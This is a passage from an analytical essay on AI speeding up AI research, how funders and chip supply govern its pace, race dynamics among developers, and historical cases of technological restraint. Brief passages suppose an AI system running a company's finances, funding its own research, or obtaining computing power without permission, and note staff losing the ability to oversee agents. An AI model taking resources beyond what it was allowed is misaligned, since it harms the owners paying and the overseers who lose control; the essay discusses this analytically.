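Some improvement loops take seconds per round, such as when an AI system rewrites the software that organises its own work. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking process could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because they involve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. The slower loops tend to need expensive equipment.

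This gives funders another way to affect the pace. Suppose each round doubles efficiency and consists mainly of a three-month training run. Four rounds fit into a year, so efficiency rises 16-fold. With half the chips, the same run takes six months, so only two rounds fit into a year and efficiency rises fourfold. Better algorithms could shorten the runs again, unless the developer uses the improvement to train a more ambitious model instead.

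The stock of chips may also determine where progress plateaus. Even a perfect algorithm can get only so much out of a given machine, and Ord thinks progress might stall well below that limit. Once researchers had exhausted the possible software improvements, further gains would require more or better chips.

Progress could still be very fast without a true explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, a year would bring what used to be a decade of progress, which Ord considers dangerous even without an explosion.

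### Doubts about the returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the claim that acceleration will be sustained is a strong one and needs strong evidence. He expects the growing difficulty of finding ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits to slow progress. One of his examples comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

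This example shows that ideas get harder to find, but not that returns are below 1. If density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold. Economists estimate λ/β by dividing the logarithm of the first increase by the logarithm of the second, which gives about 5. If better chips had increased the supply of researchers in proportion, progress would have accelerated. But the chip industry also spent more and more on factories and equipment, so the calculation credits researchers with gains that capital helped to produce. The example therefore supports Thorstad's point about bottlenecks better than his point about ideas.

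He also argues that intelligence improves much more slowly than the technology behind it. For example, chess programs have gained rating points at a fairly steady rate while their computing power grew exponentially. Ord's discussion of chess ratings shows why this is hard to interpret. Because ratings are logarithmic, a steady rise in a player's rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence in general, and progress that looks exponential on one reasonable scale may look linear on another.

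The strong evidence Thorstad demands may be impossible to get in advance. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can establish whether growth will explode, because what happens later can outweigh what was measured. Returns above 1 today are evidence for an explosion, but they might fall as the easiest improvements run out.

Naam doubts the measurements of capability. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than the trend in tests suggests, which is a problem for Tadepalli's capability estimate because it relies on that trend. But if Tadepalli's other figures are right, capability returns drop below 1 only if the time horizon for real research grows at less than 29% of the measured rate, doubling every 14 to 24 months instead of every four to seven. A slowdown that large is possible, but the uncertainty about efficiency is more pressing.

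### Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

The best evidence that AI labour already speeds up AI research is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

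The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into a single scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' are. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that most of the tests have clear right answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

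In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR's scores for unreleased models rule out a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model followed by progress at the old rate. The scores for released models alone would support that less dramatic account.

AI's share of the acceleration is harder to estimate. METR's figure of about 80% applies to the current acceleration, and METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning against Tadepalli's lower estimate.

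In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much labour AI must be adding if METR's assessment is right. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

1. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If overall progress has doubled without faster growth in training compute, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
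2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown by a factor of four to nine.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's employees informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is surprisingly close to the tenfold increase in labour in Cotra's calculation. Cotra mainly concludes that progress could soon become very fast if the acceleration compounds. But her calculation also shows how much a limited supply of experiments holds back AI researchers. The tenfold increase in labour has sped up algorithmic progress only two- or threefold. In the same model, a developer that had also increased its experiment compute tenfold would have made progress ten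 times as fast.

OpenAI has more direct evidence of what AI can do without help. It reports that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers presumably assign tasks they expect the agents to complete, so the agents could probably do less than 46% of all research tasks of that length.

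This labour also costs money. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The same sum would rent about 50 H100 chips around the clock at the price Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024. OpenAI's own costs are lower than its list prices, but if it is short of chips, it also loses the revenue from customers who would have paid for the computing time its agents use.

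Greater efficiency should make each task cheaper, but so far it has not reduced total spending, because researchers have found more for AI agents to do. OpenAI said in September that its researchers' use of coding agents was growing rapidly, and faster than use by its other teams.

### The decisions that people still make

An automated researcher can work only while somebody assigns it chips, and higher efficiency doesn't remove the need for that decision. If efficiency doubles, a chip can do twice as much research, but it can also do twice as much work for customers. A company that would rather sell the chip's time therefore has no new reason to use it for research, unless the research itself has become more valuable.

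Even a fixed stock of chips costs money to maintain. It needs electricity, and if chips last five years, the owner has to replace a fifth of them every year. Cloud companies own nearly all of the equipment that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so the two developers only partly control whether they keep it. If they stopped paying, a cloud company could rent the chips to another tenant. A government could also order the research to stop.

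People also still choose the direction of the research. The "research intern" OpenAI announced in September carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it also intends to work under human supervision. For now, its employees judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing.

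Funders could keep the authority to make decisions about research without being able to make them well. If AI systems propose the experiments, run them and summarise the results, a manager who approves the next round may know little about what it involves. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish measurements of how much research AI leads and how well staff can oversee and interrupt AI agents. If AI leads more of the research while staff become less able to control the agents, people will be funding research that they no longer meaningfully direct.

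Automation also reduces the number of people who have to agree to continue the research. A laboratory that depends on a thousand researchers can be forced to stop if enough of them resign, whatever its owners want. An automated laboratory needs only the few people who control its chips and budget, so employees' doubts are much less likely to stop the research. Stopping also becomes simpler for those few people, who could cut off the power. An outsider would then have more reason to try to influence them than to persuade researchers.

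Funders may also find it easier to keep paying for AI research than to stop. Human research requires constant effort from many people, while automated research might continue under an existing contract and a budget that nobody reviews closely. The research would then still depend on people's consent, but they might do little more to give it than pay the bill.

### AI as its own funder

An AI system would replace human funders altogether if it earned money, controlled how to spend it, and used it to pay for research. AI already generates a lot of revenue. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But this money belongs to the companies. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't own chips or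 sign a lease in its own name.

A company could get around this by letting an AI system run its finances. The owners could still legally take back control, but they might not do so while profits were good. The research would then legally have a human funder, but the AI system would decide how much to spend and on what.

How much research such a company could pay for itself depends on how much it earns from the chips that serve customers. Suppose it rents all its chips, has no other costs, and each chip that serves customers brings in m times its rent. It must then use 1/m of its chips for customers to cover the rent on all of them, and can use the rest for research. If m is 3, two-thirds of the chips are free for research. If m is 1.25, only a fifth are. Anthropic's revenue and division of compute in 2026 put it not far from the first case.

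The surplus depends on customers having no cheaper alternative. If many companies offer similar AI systems, competition pushes prices towards the cost of the chips, m falls towards 1, and the money for research disappears. Todd notes that competition from open-source models already tends to keep the price of AI below its value to customers. To fund its own research, an AI system would therefore need a lasting advantage over its rivals, which it might get by outspending them on research.

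An AI-run company's earnings would more easily support a fixed stock of chips than a rapidly growing one. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that the largest developers are planning data centres that cost far more than their current profits, and possibly more than they could raise by themselves. It concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on Anthropic's growth, though that is because others are willing to back it. An AI-run company would also have to persuade lenders, suppliers or investors to back it if it wanted to expand at the same rate. It could do without this backing if a software intelligence explosion is possible on fixed chips, but not if experiments are the bottleneck.

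An AI system might also obtain computing power without permission. The owners of the chips would then be paying for research they had not agreed to fund.

The system would also need a reason to spend money on research, since Chalmers's motivational defeaters apply to machines too. If its owners told it to maximise profit, it would fund research as long as it expected a better model to earn more than the research cost. It might well stop if customers were satisfied with the existing model, or if a competitor could copy each improvement within a few months.

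## Whether others would carry on if one developer stopped

A competitor that can copy each improvement within a few months might also be able to continue the research alone, and many people in the industry assume that somebody would. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition about slowing AI development, and signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This view depends on a developer's rivals being both willing and able to continue after it stopped.

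### Whether rivals would want to continue

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives an example in which two rivals each choose to pause or race. Gan has countries in mind, but the same reasoning applies to companies. Survival is worth 1 to each rival, and control of the technology is worth another 4. A lone racer gets all 4, and rivals who make the same choice split it equally. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all of this is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a rival's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The table gives rival A's payoff first, then rival B's.

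| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Developer A gets a higher payoff by racing than by pausing, whether developer B pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which B carries on whether or not A stops.

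Now suppose racing is more dangerous. The chance of catastrophe is 40% if one rival races and 50% if both do, and everything else stays the same.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| A races | 2.2, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7 |

A now does best by making the same choice as B. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither rival gains by switching alone. A should pause if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause. This is a trust dilemma, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Katzke and Futerman, among others, with arguing that the race to superintelligence is one. If the two risks rise further, to 50% and 70%, A does best by pausing even if B races.

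The numbers are only illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values assigned to survival and control. If control is worth 20 instead of 4, the second table becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that if coming second seems infinitely bad, it is rational to give up safety measures for speed. But in Gan's example, a catastrophe also destroys the value of control. However valuable control is, a lone racer with a 60% risk of catastrophe has only a 40% chance of getting all of it, while mutual restraint offers a 90% chance of getting half, which is better.

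Rivals' decisions depend on how dangerous they believe racing is, and they may disagree. If four of five developers think a lone racer runs a 40% risk and the fifth thinks it is 20%, the fifth still has a reason to race when the others stop. The danger can also be hard to see in any single decision. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns more points than safe development in every round. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe can each expect 59 points, while two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the accumulated risk ends in disaster. If p is above about 13%, both would do better by being safe.

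*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the more capable company gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. If it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and if it is high, restraint is the only one. Under restraint, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety knowledge and then waits. The follower carries on after the leader stops, but it also waits once it catches up, unless both are already far beyond what is safe.

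### How the number of rivals affects the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that somebody will build AI and models how carefully they will do it. In the model, n teams compete to be first. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for low capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

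Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

If μ/(e·n) is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e·n), which rises with the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e). The chance falls as μ rises, because cutting corners helps less when differences in capability are large.

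Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These are the chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
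| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

One developer's departure can therefore matter even if another builds the same AI. When fully hostile teams know nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster is 60% with five teams and 50% with four. More teams can also make a disaster less likely, for example when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because a team weak enough to cut corners is then less likely to win. But no team in the model can choose to stop, so the model provides no evidence that real developers would carry on.

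In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information makes a disaster more likely, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond when a rival speeds up, but secrecy gives a company that breaks away time to build a lead before the others notice. Frontier developers make many decisions over several years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably closer to their situation.

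### What becomes of a departing developer's resources

Rivals that want to continue also need the resources to do so. Suppose five equal developers contribute to a common stock of methods, and λ, the exponent on research input in the research production function, is 0.8. If one closes and its resources vanish, total research input falls to 80% of its former level. Research then slows by about 16% (0.8^0.8 ≈ 0.84), so five years of work take about six. If rivals take over half of the lost resources, research slows by only about 8%. If they take over all the closed developer's chips, staff and customers, research hardly slows.

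Growth in compute reduces the loss further. If the four remaining developers increase their compute fourfold each year, they replace the missing fifth in about two months. The field would then stay roughly two months behind where it would have been.

The calculation also assumes that developers share what they learn. In practice they keep much of it secret and repeat one another's experiments. If an average developer stopped, the loss might therefore be less than 16%, but it could be greater if the developer who stopped had methods that nobody else knew.

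If one developer stopped, who got its chips would depend mainly on who owned them. The cloud companies that rent equipment to OpenAI and Anthropic would look for new customers, probably including other AI developers. Google has its own data centres, so it could stop frontier research without releasing them to a rival. Researchers could move to a competitor and take what they know with them, though those who think the work is too dangerous might refuse.

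Customers can only move to another developer if it has enough chips to serve them. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that other companies could run it on their own machines. That would serve more users, but much of the revenue would go to those companies.

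A developer that wants to slow the field may achieve more by staying in business than by closing. If it stops improving its models but keeps serving customers and doing safety research, its rivals do not get its chips, staff or revenue. It cannot do this indefinitely, because customers will leave as better models appear.

Rivals may also cut their own research if one developer stops. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each put half their compute into research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If one company cuts its research to almost nothing, the others face less competition and reduce theirs to 35% of compute. By the model's equations, they then take about 20 months instead of 18.

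These figures come from an invented scenario, and the rivals' reaction depends on how much they stand to win. With a smaller prize, a modest slowdown by one company would make the others speed up. If the third company closes, the remaining two put only 11% of their compute into research and take nearly 28 months. But that large effect depends on assuming that the total danger stays the same when a company leaves, which gives each remaining company more reason to worry about its own contribution. If the danger from each company stays the same instead, the incentive to race falls by about 10% rather than 40%.

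### The falling cost of catching up

Poorer developers could take over more easily if the necessary compute kept falling. Older estimates have the pretraining compute needed for a given capability falling about threefold a year, while MIRI's December 2025 analysis puts the rate at 16- to 60-fold. The table applies these rates to a training run of 10^26 operations, which costs about $70 million at the chip price used earlier.

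| Yearly fall in compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $23 million | $7.8 million | $2.6 million |
| 16-fold | $4.4 million | $270,000 | $17,000 |
| 60-fold | $1.2 million | $19,000 | $320 |

At the lowest rate, matching a three-year-old frontier model still takes a well-funded company, while at the highest a hobbyist could do it. The highest rate is hard to believe, because the cost of matching GPT-2 fell only 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, and that includes savings from cheaper hardware. But GPT-2 was a small model without the later stages of training, which have improved greatly since, so this comparison may understate progress on newer models.

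Both ends of MIRI's range come from the same data. Its researcher calculated a separate rate for each level of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several tests. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. His overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

One objection is that the results vary enormously, from about twofold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another. The 30,000-fold line starts with Grok 3, which used an exceptional amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less, and nobody thinks algorithms improved that much in a week. But removing Grok 3 and another unusually large model leaves the median unchanged and lowers the average only to 44-fold.

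The comparison also favours newer models in other ways. Their developers are more likely to have tuned them to the tests. Reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to answering. Most importantly for followers, a small model can learn from a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. The small model's total leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, even though distillation depends on it.

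### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, are Chinese, so their lag behind closed American models roughly measures the gap between the two countries. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months in early 2026.

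The gap is wider on some other measures. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private tests. The difference suggests that some trailing developers have prepared for the public questions.

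All these figures compare released models. Leading developers also have stronger unreleased models, so followers are further behind the frontier than measured, unless followers are also holding back models of similar strength.

The gaps can be used as a rough check on the efficiency estimates. A follower that trains with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 25 months behind if the necessary compute falls threefold a year, 10 months behind if it falls 16-fold and 7 months behind if it falls 60-fold. The measured gaps fit the higher rates better. But outsiders do not know how much compute the leaders or the Chinese developers use, and a follower with half the leader's compute would be only about eight months behind even at the threefold rate.

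### Followers' dependence on leaders

A trailing developer's current speed may depend on the leader's work. It can distil the leader's models, hire its researchers, read its papers or steal its methods. It also learns from each release what is possible, and can avoid approaches that have already failed. When the leader stops, this help runs out. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026) argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

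Gan's two-country model puts this into an equation:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Suppose the follower is six months behind the leader and both advance 10 units a month, so the gap is 60 units. Two of the follower's 10 units come from its own research and eight from the leader, which makes δ 8/60, or about 13%. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as the gap shrinks. After six months, its speed has fallen to 4.5 units a month. It catches up after twelve months and then continues at 2 units a month. If all its progress had come from its own research, it would have caught up in six months and continued at 10.

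Gan's full calibration gives a similar result, with 81% of the follower's initial progress coming from the leader. Gan inferred this share, rather than measuring it, by working backwards from a six-month gap and a twelve-month catch-up time. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. If the twelve-month figure is wrong, the 81% is unsupported.

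Barnett's finding that many innovations needed only a few chips suggests that followers could do more by themselves. He concludes that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. Developers outside the American frontier companies, including DeepSeek in China, contributed some of those innovations. But without a leader, a follower would have to pay for more of the failed experiments, which his figures leave out.

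The argument from dependence also requires all the leaders to stop. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 when it appeared in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. If Anthropic alone had stopped that day, followers could still have learned from OpenAI's and Google's later models, but they would have had no such source if every American frontier developer had stopped.

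### Suppliers that are harder to replace

Few organisations can afford frontier research, but AI developers face more competition than their suppliers do. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the supply chain, compares the chain's layers on an index of market concentration. The index sums the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so five equal companies score 2,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000.

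| Layer | Concentration |
|---|---|
| Use of AI models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| Memory chips | 4,174 |
| Chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 9,804 |
| Lithography, which prints circuits on chips | the maximum |

Others are more likely to carry on if the company that stops trains models than if it makes lithography machines. If the dominant maker of those machines stopped supplying them, every developer would find new chips harder to get. Existing machines and chips would keep working, so research would not stop immediately, but developers could no longer count on the growth in compute that has supported their progress.

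### Catching up and leading an explosion

Even a follower that can match today's best model might be unable to continue at the leader's pace. Catching up is getting cheaper, but it involves repeating something that has already worked, whereas an intelligence explosion requires a series of new improvements at an increasing pace.

When progress accelerates, a constant delay also produces a growing gap in capability. Suppose a leader's capability doubles in twelve months, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and a follower takes the same path three months later. After twelve months the leader is 1.25 times as capable as the follower. After 22.5 months it is three times as capable, although the follower is still three months behind.

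If the leader stops, the follower has to find the remaining improvements with its own chips. In the equation for AI-run research, a tenth of the chips took nearly twenty years to produce gains that the full stock produced in about three. In a less extreme example from Gan's two-country model, a leader pauses for 36 months while a follower that started six months behind keeps going. The follower passes the leader but then has no one to learn from, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date. After the pause, the leader retakes the lead and is first to reach AI that surpasses human experts, in month 39.6.

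The result depends on the follower having far less research capacity. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The rivals most able to carry on an intelligence explosion are therefore those that already have frontier-scale compute or can take over the chips of a developer that stops.

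## What other technologies show about inevitability and restraint

People who expect some rival to carry on AI research often assume that someone will eventually build any technology that is possible and useful. Bostrom's completion conjecture is a careful version of this belief. The history of other technologies gives it some support, but people have also left valuable technologies unbuilt for decades despite knowing how to make them.

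### Simultaneous invention

The best-known evidence for inevitability is a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time, which the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) compiled in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six men who said they had been first to apply electricity to the railway. They suggested, in a question that Kelly (2010) quotes, that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

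Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further and held that all discoveries are in principle multiple, so a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. But in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he attached two conditions. Discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and when a good number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Funding affects the second condition, because investigators need time, equipment and something to live on.

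The list does show that an invention rarely needs a particular inventor. Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone at almost the same time as Alexander Graham Bell, so the world would probably have had telephones without Bell. But simultaneous inventions happen only when people are already working on the same problem, as Bell and Gray were, so the list provides no evidence about what happens when nobody pays for the work.

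It also doesn't show how often someone else would have come up with the same invention. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects several estimates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average project was half finished, researchers would be beaten to the result in about 2.5% of projects before finishing them. A study of protein structures found that 2.9% had more than one independent discoverer. Only about 0.02% of successful American patent applications faced a formal dispute over who had invented something first.

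Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long a discovery would wait if its discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it in any year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. Ideas that look important in advance attract more people, and if that raises the yearly chance to 10%, the chance of a twenty-year wait falls to 12%.

A machine that can do AI research is a very conspicuous goal, so the higher rate is the better guide. But that rate depends on how many people are looking, and a well-funded field loses many of its spare inventors when the money goes. Suppose four equally good teams together produce the 10% yearly chance of success, and three of them lose their funding. The yearly chance drops to 2.6%, and the chance that nobody succeeds within twenty years rises from 12% to 59%.

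A discovery can also go unused for years if nobody develops it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, when bacterial illness was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

### Competition between states and companies

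Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism, but the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a version of it in 2015. In his account, which he calls "military–economic adaptationism", societies can refuse a useful technology, but those that adopt it win wars and markets, and the others then have to copy them or decline. Dafoe argues that this competitive pressure is easier to see over centuries and across many countries than in one country over a few years, where politics and custom may decide which technologies people use.

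Dafoe's argument is stronger than the list of inventions because it explains why someone would pay for a technology. Someone still has to pay, because competition produces technology only by giving armies and companies a reason to fund it. The argument also implies that restraint can last when a technology offers little advantage, the advantage comes late, or rivals are few. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns. Historians dispute how complete the ban was, but Japan was largely closed to foreigners for most of that time, so the case fits Dafoe's theory quite well.

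### Technologies that people held back from

Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, thinks that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. She writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies", and lists valuable ones that safety or ethical concerns have slowed. They range from Covid vaccines, which were delayed for months by trials, to human cloning, which has been held back for decades. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower category, the "resisted technological temptation", in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. This excludes technologies that nobody wanted to buy.

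Of the cases in the sources on restraint, AI Impacts has studied nuclear power most closely, and countries made very different choices about it. France produces about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, 94% of Italian voters rejected new ones. Germany decided to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and planned to close its last plants in April 2023. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth about $0.2 billion a year. On these figures, Germany chose to give up nuclear power despite a real incentive to keep it.

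In the United States, it is harder to tell whether nuclear power stalled by choice or because it was unprofitable. Regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. From 1979 to 2012, no company started a reactor that it went on to finish. Because companies built so few, they never learned to build them more cheaply. American nuclear power is now too expensive to compete, partly because of these earlier decisions.

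American restraint on nuclear power now looks more like a delay than an abandonment, because opposition that had held for forty years weakened once a few rich customers wanted the electricity badly enough. Jamison's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* (2026) reports that some of the largest technology companies have embraced nuclear power because their data centres need so much electricity. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry for the Benefit of AI Firms* agrees about the cause and says that the revival almost exclusively serves AI.

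Supersonic airliners illustrate dependence on funders better than they illustrate restraint. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971 because of its cost and environmental effects, and in 1973 US regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Britain and France still built Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only their national airlines ever bought it. The ban was a choice, and it closed off many routes, but high fuel use and a shortage of passengers would have hurt Concorde even without it. People still knew how to fly at twice the speed of sound when the service ended. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, so the end of supersonic passenger flight may turn out to be temporary.

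Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted longer but required less sacrifice. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and many governments soon banned using the method to make a human baby. A nonbinding United Nations declaration followed in 2005. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys, which removed much of the doubt about whether the method could work in primates. Still, nobody has produced a verified human clone. Revulsion and concern for the child's health partly explain this, as does the small number of people who would pay for a clone. Grace notes that countries hold back from genetic changes to humans without any explicit agreement, even though such changes might make them more competitive. That is true, but the gain would take a generation to arrive, which is much too slow to frighten a rival government.

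In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. His small team had broken the norm against heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit. Other scientists condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No race to edit embryos followed, and in 2021 China extended its criminal law to cover implanting edited or cloned human embryos. This restraint has not yet been tested against strong demand, because the method is still too risky for most parents to want it. If it becomes safe, demand could be large.

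Biological weapons provide the best evidence that somebody will continue despite a ban. The United States renounced them in 1969, and an international treaty banning their development and production took effect in 1975. The American decision was a real choice, but the country gave up little, since military planners doubted the weapons' usefulness and it already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

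The treaty had no inspectors, so signatories could not tell whether the others were complying or hiding a programme. Even so, the Soviet programme depended on state funding and shrank sharply after the Soviet Union collapsed. Countries also sometimes forgo weapons that have military value. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Some of those countries could rely on an ally's weapons instead, but a company leaving the AI frontier would have no such substitute.

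### Who gains and who decides

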